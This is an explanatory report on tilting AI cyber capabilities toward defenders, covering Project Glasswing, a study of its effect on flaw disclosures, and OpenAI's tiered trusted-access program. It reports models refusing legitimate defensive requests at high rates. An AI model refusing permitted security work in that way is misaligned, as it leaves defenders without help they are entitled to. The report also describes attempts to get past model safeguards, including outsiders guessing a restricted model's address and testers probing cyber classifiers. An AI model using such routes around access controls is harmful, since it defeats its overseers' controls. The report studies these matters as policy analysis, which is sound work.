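# Strategies to tilt AI cyber capabilities toward defenders

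## What it means to favor defenders when both sides use the same AI

Strategies to tilt AI cyber capabilities toward defenders aim to make AI more useful to people who protect computer systems than to people who break into them. AI companies, governments and software makers all use them. Some strategies control who gets a powerful model first. Others fund repairs to shared software, replace the programming languages and chips that make certain mistakes possible, or require manufacturers and public agencies to fix or scrap equipment they would otherwise leave alone. The need for these strategies grew sharply in 2026, as AI models became able to find security flaws and write working attacks with little or no human help.

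A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. Many of the worst flaws are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not. They are common in software written in the older languages C and C++. A logic flaw is a mistake in what the program's design allows, such as a missing permission check. A configuration flaw is a weakness in how someone set up sound software, such as a default password or an administration page open to the internet.

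Finding a flaw takes the same work whoever does it. A model that finds a missing check in a program gives the same answer to the maintainer who will repair it and to the thief who will exploit it. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee on behalf of an association of large AI developers, described defensive AI systems as "friendly attackers". Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this proof partly explains why users saw few false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

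### The life of a flaw

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between attackers and defenders as a race on each flaw. Both sides first have to detect the flaw. The attacker then has to build an exploit and use it, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The defender's process is longer, and the attacker can strike at any point during it.

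An attacker who finds a software flaw first can use it in secret. The flaw is a zero-day if attacks are already under way when it becomes public and defenders have no patch. If a researcher or an AI system finds the flaw first and reports it, the software's maintainers start by triaging the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is, and whether someone has already reported it. While the report waits in the queue, someone else can find the same flaw.

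The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes details only after a fix exists or a fixed period, often 90 days, has passed. Once public, the flaw carries a CVE, the common identifier for disclosed vulnerabilities, and counts as a known vulnerability. The delay protects users only as long as no attacker finds the flaw independently. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI undermines this condition because many people can now cheaply find the same flaw by running capable models on the same code.

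Releasing a patch protects the users who install it, but it also helps attackers target those who haven't. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out the flaw. Landolt and colleagues report that the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

Patch deployment, which means installing a released fix on the machines that run the software, is usually the slowest step. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites earlier measurements showing that about 80 percent of flaws had a patch by the time they became public. Yet after a hundred days, only about half of all machines had patches for half of all flaws. Some organizations cannot tolerate the downtime, and others fear that a patch will break working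 software.

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Apache software, is an example of this pattern. A security researcher told Apache about it on November 24, 2021, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on December 9. Lohn and Jackson note that many vulnerable systems were still on the internet four months later.

### What AI models could do by late 2026

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier exercises, Zero Energy had no planted route for models to find, and its security controls were stronger. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs.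 Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

Those prices are startling, but the test conditions favored the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error made the task easier, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, 52 percent on evading detection, and no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

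AI models are clearly getting better at cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models AISI tested exceeded that trend, although the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

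Outside the laboratory, the clearest effect so far is on repair. In May 2026, 21 large organizations disclosed 262 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, according to the research group Epoch AI. Better models explain only part of this increase, because spending on finding flaws jumped at the same time. By November the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. None of these attacks relied on a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

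### The head start and differential access

If attackers and defenders get the same AI model on the same day, the effects might cancel out. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows this mathematically by treating open flaws as a queue that discovery fills and repair empties. When AI speeds up both sides fourfold, flaws pass through the queue faster, but the typical number of open flaws stays the same. The queue grows when only attackers use AI.

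The two sides' gains cancel out only if AI speeds up all of the defender's work, including installing patches. Lohn and Jackson's model keeps installation at its human pace, which leaves the defender worse off. If exploits and patches both took no time to write, 30 percent more systems would be exposed on the hundredth day, according to CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of their work. This is because writing the exploit was the only delay that mattered for the attacker, whereas the defender was rarely held up by writing the patch.

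Defenders benefit when they have more capable AI than attackers do. A head start, the time between defenders getting an AI capability and attackers getting an equivalent one, creates that gap. In Landolt and colleagues' game, an AI company chooses when each side receives a new model, and defenders do best when they receive it first. Public release gives both sides the new model and an embargo leaves both with the old one, so neither creates a gap. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction because a panel of language models estimated the skill levels used in the game.

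The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had already given the general idea a name. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines differential access as shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. It offers developers three approaches, which grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous:

- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, perhaps even publishing it for download, and uses subsidies or partnerships to get important defenders to adopt it.
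- Manage access, for the middle of the range. The developer sorts users into tiers. In the IAPS example, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers get a version that can write a demonstration exploit but will not plan a campaign against a chosen target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.
- Deny by default, for capabilities that could give a criminal gang the reach of a state. Only a few vetted defenders get in, possibly through a supervised service that the developer runs itself.

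Defenders come first in all three. IAPS insists on this because a ban that also covers defenders can produce what it calls an "offensive overhang," in which hostile states build or steal similar systems before the organizations they attack have had a chance to prepare.

Strict vetting shuts out water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are already favored targets for attackers and could rarely pass it. IAPS therefore recommends choosing defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing took this approach by giving selected companies early use of Mythos Preview. But access to a model doesn't by itself repair vulnerable systems, and IAPS researchers complained in Lawfare in 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection where the need was greatest.

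### A simple model

A short formula shows why access alone may achieve little. Take all the flaws that attackers could otherwise use over some period. The share that defenders remove in time is

f × p × d

where f is the share of those flaws that defenders find, p is the share of found flaws that get a patch, and d is the share of patches that users install before attackers catch up.

As an illustration, if defenders find 60 percent of the flaws, patch half of what they find, and get half of those patches installed in time, they remove 15 percent of the attackers' opportunities (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15). A model that found every flaw would raise that only to 25 percent. Raising the patching and installation rates to 80 percent each, with discovery still at 60 percent, would raise it to 38 percent. Patching and installation have the most room to improve in this example, and better discovery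 doesn't raise either rate.

The value of d also depends on the attacker's speed. If faster exploit writing cuts d from 0.5 to 0.2 and defenders change nothing, the original 15 percent falls to 6 percent.

A more formal treatment arrives at a similar product. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker and a defender race to find a flaw, and the attacker has to pay for the search. The attacker gives up when

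m × μ > v × r / c

Here m is the defender's capacity for discovery, μ is the speed of repair, v is the value to the attacker of each unit of time inside the system, r is the productivity of the attacker's search, and c is the cost of a unit of search. Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters an attacker as much as doubling the capacity for discovery. If cheap AI doubles r and halves c, the threshold the defender must meet to deter an attack becomes four times as high.

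The f × p × d model covers only software flaws, but many intruders log in with a stolen password. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

It also treats the three terms as independent, although a surge of new reports can overwhelm the people who triage them and lower p. It scores a patch that nobody installs as zero, but the true value may be negative if the patch leads attackers to a flaw they would not otherwise have found.

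The supply of flaws may never run out, because new code brings new ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that a flaw can attract more attackers the longer it stays open, so a few neglected flaws may account for most of the harm. An average like d would not show this.

Old code may never run out of flaws to find, either. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of discovery as falling over time t in proportion to 1/tᵏ. For simple automated testing, which floods a program with inputs until something crashes, k is around 3, and the method can only ever find a finite number of flaws. For groups of human researchers, k is about 0.4. When k is below 1, the total has no limit, and searching faster just finds more flaws to fix.

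Nobody knows yet which pattern AI follows. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, which suggests that a well-kept codebase can nearly run out of flaws to find. The Linux kernel's thousand patches a month suggest that very large codebases are far from that point.

### Where each strategy acts

Some strategies raise one of the multiplied factors, and others reduce the number of flaws that enter the calculation. Secure by design is the principle that manufacturers, not users, should make products safe before sale and keep them patched. An edge device is a router, firewall or similar machine between an internal network and the internet. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so no access rule can control who uses it.

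| Strategy | How it helps defenders | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Early or privileged access to frontier models | Defenders search before attackers have an equivalent model | f, and d through the head start |
| Paid AI repair of open-source code | Maintainers receive tested patches along with the reports | f and p |
| Memory-safe languages and hardware | Programmers create fewer memory-safety flaws, or the processor blocks their use | The number of usable flaws |
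| Secure-by-design law | Manufacturers must sell safer products and support them with updates | p and d, and the number of flaws |
| Retiring exposed edge devices | Owners remove machines that will never get another patch | Flaws for which p is zero |
| Limits on the offensive skill of open-weight models | Attackers wait longer for a capable model they can run freely | d, through the head start |
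| National strategies | Governments fund, coordinate or order the other measures | Any of these |

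## Project Glasswing: early access for selected companies

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to release the model generally, and gave a selected group access for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners. Besides Anthropic itself, they are the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

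Most of the launch partners are the kind of defender that IAPS had recommended: suppliers whose fixes also protect their customers. The model needs little human guidance to find vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how it reads a program's code, identifies places where it might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and the skill emerged as its reasoning about code and its autonomy improved.

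On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. The new group included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had mostly lacked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these organizations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### How long the exclusive period lasted

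Counted from the April announcement, the launch partners' lead lasted 63 days. It ended on June 9, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone under the name Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was closer to three months.

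But Fable 5 did not give the public the cyber capabilities that had led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview private. Separate AI systems check each request and send those about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. For cyber work, Anthropic gave the unrestricted version, Claude Mythos 5, only to Glasswing partners, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A US government order interrupted access to both models later that month. This separation depends on how hard the safeguards are to trick. An external bug bounty found no general way around them in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress toward one in a brief trial.

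A head start lasts only until attackers get an equivalent model, and other developers were not far behind. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Glasswing began. Mosk reports that on a test built from 898 real flaws, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 and Mythos Preview for 157. OpenAI restricted risky cyber uses in GPT-5.5's public version, so ordinary criminals could not simply use all of that skill. On cyber tasks, the leading Chinese models performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, attackers using Chinese models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

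The partners' real advantage therefore probably lasted several months, long enough to search a lot of code. It is less clear whether they could also fix that code in that time.

### What the partners found

By May 22, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first-month update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had each found hundreds. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

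These are the partners' own counts, and the severity ratings may be too high. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers upheld the model's high or critical rating for only 62 percent of the findings they checked.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects other companies' web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. The company tried the model on more than 50 code repositories, and Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*, reported that it could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious attack. That makes triage harder, because a team that postpones every minor bug may leave in place flaws that are dangerous in combination. In *Defend against frontier cyber models*, Cloudflare's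 engineers argue that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch.

Firefox is the easiest case to check because the fixes appeared in a public release. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 148. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 for Firefox 150, according to its post *The zero-days are numbered*. Of those 271, 180 were serious enough that an attacker might only need a user to visit a malicious page, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 bugs from all sources in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. The reports were also better than AI bug reports had been a few months earlier, when open-source projects mostly knew them as plausible-looking mistakes that were easy to generate and slow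 to check, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

Mozilla's ambitious conclusion from this is that the supply of defects is finite. Automated testing had always missed some bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one of them. That advantage shrinks if a model can find everything a person can, and Mozilla found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Finding many bugs at once doesn't show that the supply is finite, though. A steady fall in new discoveries over later releases would be better evidence, and Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. Firefox is also a favorable case for defenders, since one organization controls the code and can send updates straight to users.

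The security writer Bruce Schneier called the Firefox figure "an extraordinary number" in April, but he was much less impressed by Anthropic's May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, pointed out that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

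Anthropic explained its secrecy by saying that the usual 90-day disclosure period had not ended. That is a reasonable answer for that period, but later delays are harder to excuse. Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures on May 22, but Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update it until the project was almost five months old. The benchmarks Anthropic cites for the model's superiority mainly measure how well it writes exploits, so they don't settle Schneier's point about finding flaws. Firefox's jump from 22 to 271 is more relevant, but Mozilla was not running a controlled comparison of the two models.

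### Mosk's comparison with companies outside the project

A company that uses a new tool might have found more flaws that year anyway. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of access from such trends. It compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

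Mosk's treated group has 13 members, the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined on May 19. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's rules had excluded them since September 2025, so none of them could join later and blur the comparison. From the official list of CVEs and China's national database, Mosk counted the flaws that each firm published every month from October 2025 to September 2026. His equation is

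log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and "access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs permanent differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect absorbs whatever happened to everyone at once. That leaves β as the extra growth at the Glasswing firms.

The estimate for β is 0.784, which means disclosures were about 120 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Each firm disclosed about 36 additional flaws per month, compared with a previous average of 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent. Disclosures increased in every class of flaw Mosk examined, so trivial bugs don't account for the rise.

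The table converts Mosk's main estimates into percentages. The 95 percent intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, all flaws | 120% | 46% to 229% |
| Chinese firms, high-impact flaws only | 150% | 66% to 278% |
| Leaving out Anthropic | 137% | 58% to 255% |
| Allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend | 99% | 32% to 199% |
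| Allowing for earlier access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to 18% |

Several of these checks support the main result. The pretend launch shows no effect, as it should. In the months before the partners had access, Mosk found no significant difference in trend between the two groups. The effect remains large when any single Glasswing firm is removed. With only 13 treated firms, standard methods can make a result look more certain than it is, so Mosk calculated the interval in twelve ways. Its lower end was above zero in eleven of them.

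The last three comparisons with real access dates give a much wider range than the headline estimate. Chinese firms could not use any Anthropic model, so part of their gap with the Glasswing firms may come from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated effect of Mythos to about 63 percent. But the adjustment may be too large, because it attributes the March increase to Opus even though launch partners were already using Mythos that month.

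The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives an even smaller rise, and the interval includes zero. These firms resemble the partners more closely than Chinese router makers do. But Mosk had to stop this comparison in May, before the second round of partners joined, and the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months than later. Cloudflare, one of the 26 firms in the comparison group, already had access, and others may have too, since Anthropic did not name its 40-odd additional organizations.

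A count of CVEs can also miss many bugs. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, yet it published no CVEs in April or May and about one a month over the summer. A business that runs its own software can often repair it without a public notice. Conversely, a vendor that used to fix its own discoveries without announcing them could raise its count just by starting to publish them.

### Did the model cause the increase?

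Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software suppliers as partners. These firms have big security teams and plenty of money, so they may have responded faster to every advance in AI. Mosk's checks for earlier trends reduce this concern, but they cannot rule out the effect of an unrelated change that same spring.

The best evidence for a direct effect is the increase in flaws that the firms discovered internally. A Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before access and 32 a month afterwards. Judging by their dates, most appear to be new finds rather than an old backlog, because the number of flaws published more than three months after receiving an identifier did not increase.

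But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm per month, and they account for more of the total increase than internal finds do. Most outside researchers had no access to Mythos. Many were newcomers, and public AI tools may well have helped them. The firms' own access to Mythos therefore cannot explain the whole rise, even though the headline estimate includes all of it.

China's disclosure rules also complicate the comparison. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to the government within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk's method compares growth, so a constant difference in rules doesn't affect it, but a sudden tightening in April 2026 would. He looked for signs of one, but publicly recorded flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 per month before the launch to 193 after it, and more independent researchers were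 credited for them. He could not rule out that Chinese authorities were withholding flaws that never reached any public database.

The evidence supports a real and probably large increase in disclosures, but "more than doubled" comes from one comparison. An effect of 40 to 120 percent is a safer summary of the estimates.

### Fixes, bug hunters and attacks

If finding flaws becomes easy, the teams that fix them can fall behind. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outsiders' discoveries to vendors and records when each fix appears. Glasswing vendors were no slower to release fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The organizations that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

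These figures leave out flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the 13 firms in Mosk's study published about 470 more per month than expected. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is crude, since the 10,000 come from a larger group and include bugs that will never need a CVE, but the gap is large enough to suggest a backlog. Anthropic says the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws.

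Many outside researchers earn money from bug bounties, in which a company pays for each valid report, so they had reason to worry when they suddenly had to compete with the company's own AI. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. They were just as likely to remain active.

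This is good news for software that the first partners did not make, although the estimate is rough. The interval for the decline is 7 to 80 percent, and some of the decline may have begun before Mythos. The loss is also small, at about one flaw every two years even for researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing code. The Glasswing firms as a whole received more outside help than before because newcomers sent in so many reports.

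Mosk finds that, among newly published flaws in Glasswing products, the share that attackers were already exploiting fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms. The number of these zero-days did not change significantly. The share can fall sharply even if attackers carry on as before, because the firms now publish far more flaws. The 13 firms together have about four zero-days a month. That is 1.1 percent of the roughly 380 flaws they published each month before the launch, but less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 1,500 they published each month afterwards.

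Mosk calls this dilution and treats the falling share as suggestive. It means that attackers were not using most of the added flaws. Defenders may have removed some of these flaws before an attacker found them, but the falling share doesn't prove it. A fall in the number of zero-days would be stronger evidence, but it could take a while to appear because attackers had probably prepared many of the exploits they used in 2026 before the project began.

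The count offers some reassurance about the risk of publishing so many flaws at once, because attacks on Glasswing products did not double. However, the data cannot rule out a moderate rise or fall, and this part of the study covers only flaws published by the end of May, before the largest wave of disclosures.

In terms of the earlier formula, Glasswing clearly raised f, the share of flaws that defenders find, and vendors seem to have kept up with at least the flaws they disclosed. Mosk's data don't show whether customers installed the patches, so they can't be used to estimate d, the share of patches that users install in time.

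### Access by guesswork

On April 7, the first day of the exclusive period, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for the contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed the model's web address from what it knew of Anthropic's past practice and was still using the model two weeks later.

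There are no reports that the group attacked anything. A member told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models and had no wish to cause havoc, according to Information Security Buzz. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of damage to its core systems. The incident is still a concern for the strategy, because a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could have tried the same guess and would not have told a journalist. Adding 150 organizations also adds many more employees and contractors. Anthropic requires each new partner to meet its security standards, but that only helps if the standards cover those people too.

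### Who was left out

Selective access protects the customers of selected companies first. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an early analysis of the project, many schools, hospitals and utilities outside it cannot afford advanced defenses and may move to cloud services run by the few large companies that get the best models early. This could improve their security, but it would make more of the internet depend on those companies. The launch list also gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over competitors that were not on it, such as Fortinet and SentinelOne.

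Anthropic's second round added water and healthcare organizations, but the 100-million-person standard still favors large ones. A small hospital benefits only when its supplier ships a patch and someone at the hospital installs it. Anthropic has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need advanced cyber tools. OpenAI's program addresses the same problem by admitting far more users.

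All the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, and European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. The Trump administration reportedly resisted an earlier plan to add 70 organizations. In June, after working with the US government, Anthropic expanded the project to include partners in more than 15 countries, which partly addressed the European complaint.

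Chinese and Russian firms remained excluded. Mosk compares this to an export control imposed by a company. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to deny a rival's government a powerful hacking tool, but it also leaves flaws in products used in other countries. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which criminals gather into large networks of infected devices. Those networks can attack targets anywhere, including the customers of Glasswing's partners.

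## OpenAI's trusted access program and the defensive tools of AI developers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a broader form of differential access than Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anyone who works in security can apply, and OpenAI relaxes its models' restrictions according to how much it trusts the applicant. The program started as a pilot on February 5, 2026. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

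The program exists because AI companies' safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the wording of a request to find vulnerabilities doesn't show whether a maintainer or a thief sent it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to a break-in, according to a security vendor's comment in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

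### What each tier may ask for

OpenAI has two ways of stopping dangerous requests. It uses separate software to screen requests and block suspicious ones, and it trains its models to refuse some tasks. Basic trusted access loosens the screening. OpenAI's Cyber models are also trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a known vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live website.

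In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defense, such as reviewing code, triaging flaws, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds work that looks like an attack, including exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

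OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large gap between the tiers in how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95.0 percent. The test uses requests that Blue isn't meant for, so it is a poor measure of Blue's value for reviewing code. But a Blue user who needs a chain of exploits to prove that a flaw is serious usually won't get one.

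Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key that makes their accounts harder to steal. In April, the identity check used a photo of a government ID, according to Willison (2026). Organizations describe their security work and how they want to use the models. Everyone must work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest special model, also accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

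An ID check confirms who a user is, but not whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. Monitoring can catch some abuse, but it also has a downside for honest users. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no record of a customer's requests, so details of unpatched flaws may end up on OpenAI's systems.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Cyber

Fortune (2026) reported that the February pilot accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Individuals could verify their identity online, while teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation.

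On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

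Willison pointed out that the most capable version still required a separate application, despite OpenAI's emphasis on self-service. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations. Eight were banks or investment companies, five were also Glasswing launch partners, and none was a hospital or a utility.

The early Cyber models were mainly more permissive than the ordinary models. OpenAI did not expect the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The full version, released in June, scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but worse in another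 that also graded the quality of its vulnerability reports. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, was a much bigger step. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI's researchers used it to write exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, more than five times as many as they had written with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. They also found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had been searching it with Anthropic's models since early in the year.

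Much of GPT-6 Cyber's skill at writing exploits came from GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI built it on. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026). Astra had already scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If the test conditions were the same, about 10 points of the 16-point gain over GPT-5.6 Cyber came from Astra.

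OpenAI rated both models "Critical", the level above High. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this meant that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI still released Astra to the public in September, but blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers at first and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

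### Did access narrow as the models improved?

The program gained users over the year, but access to its newest models became more restricted. The table shows the rules OpenAI listed at the end of November.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
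| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

In August, individuals could get either the Blue or the Red tier, and Blue gave them fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then a state-of-the-art model for cyber work. By late November, Red was open only to organizations, with a few exceptions. An independent researcher with Blue faced the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6 Astra and all 6.1 and 6.2 models.

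Some of these restrictions may be temporary. On November 21, OpenAI said it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, and by the end of the month it had done so for those whose organizations also had Red. But a defender who waits several months for a usable version has little head start left, because Chinese models are only months behind.

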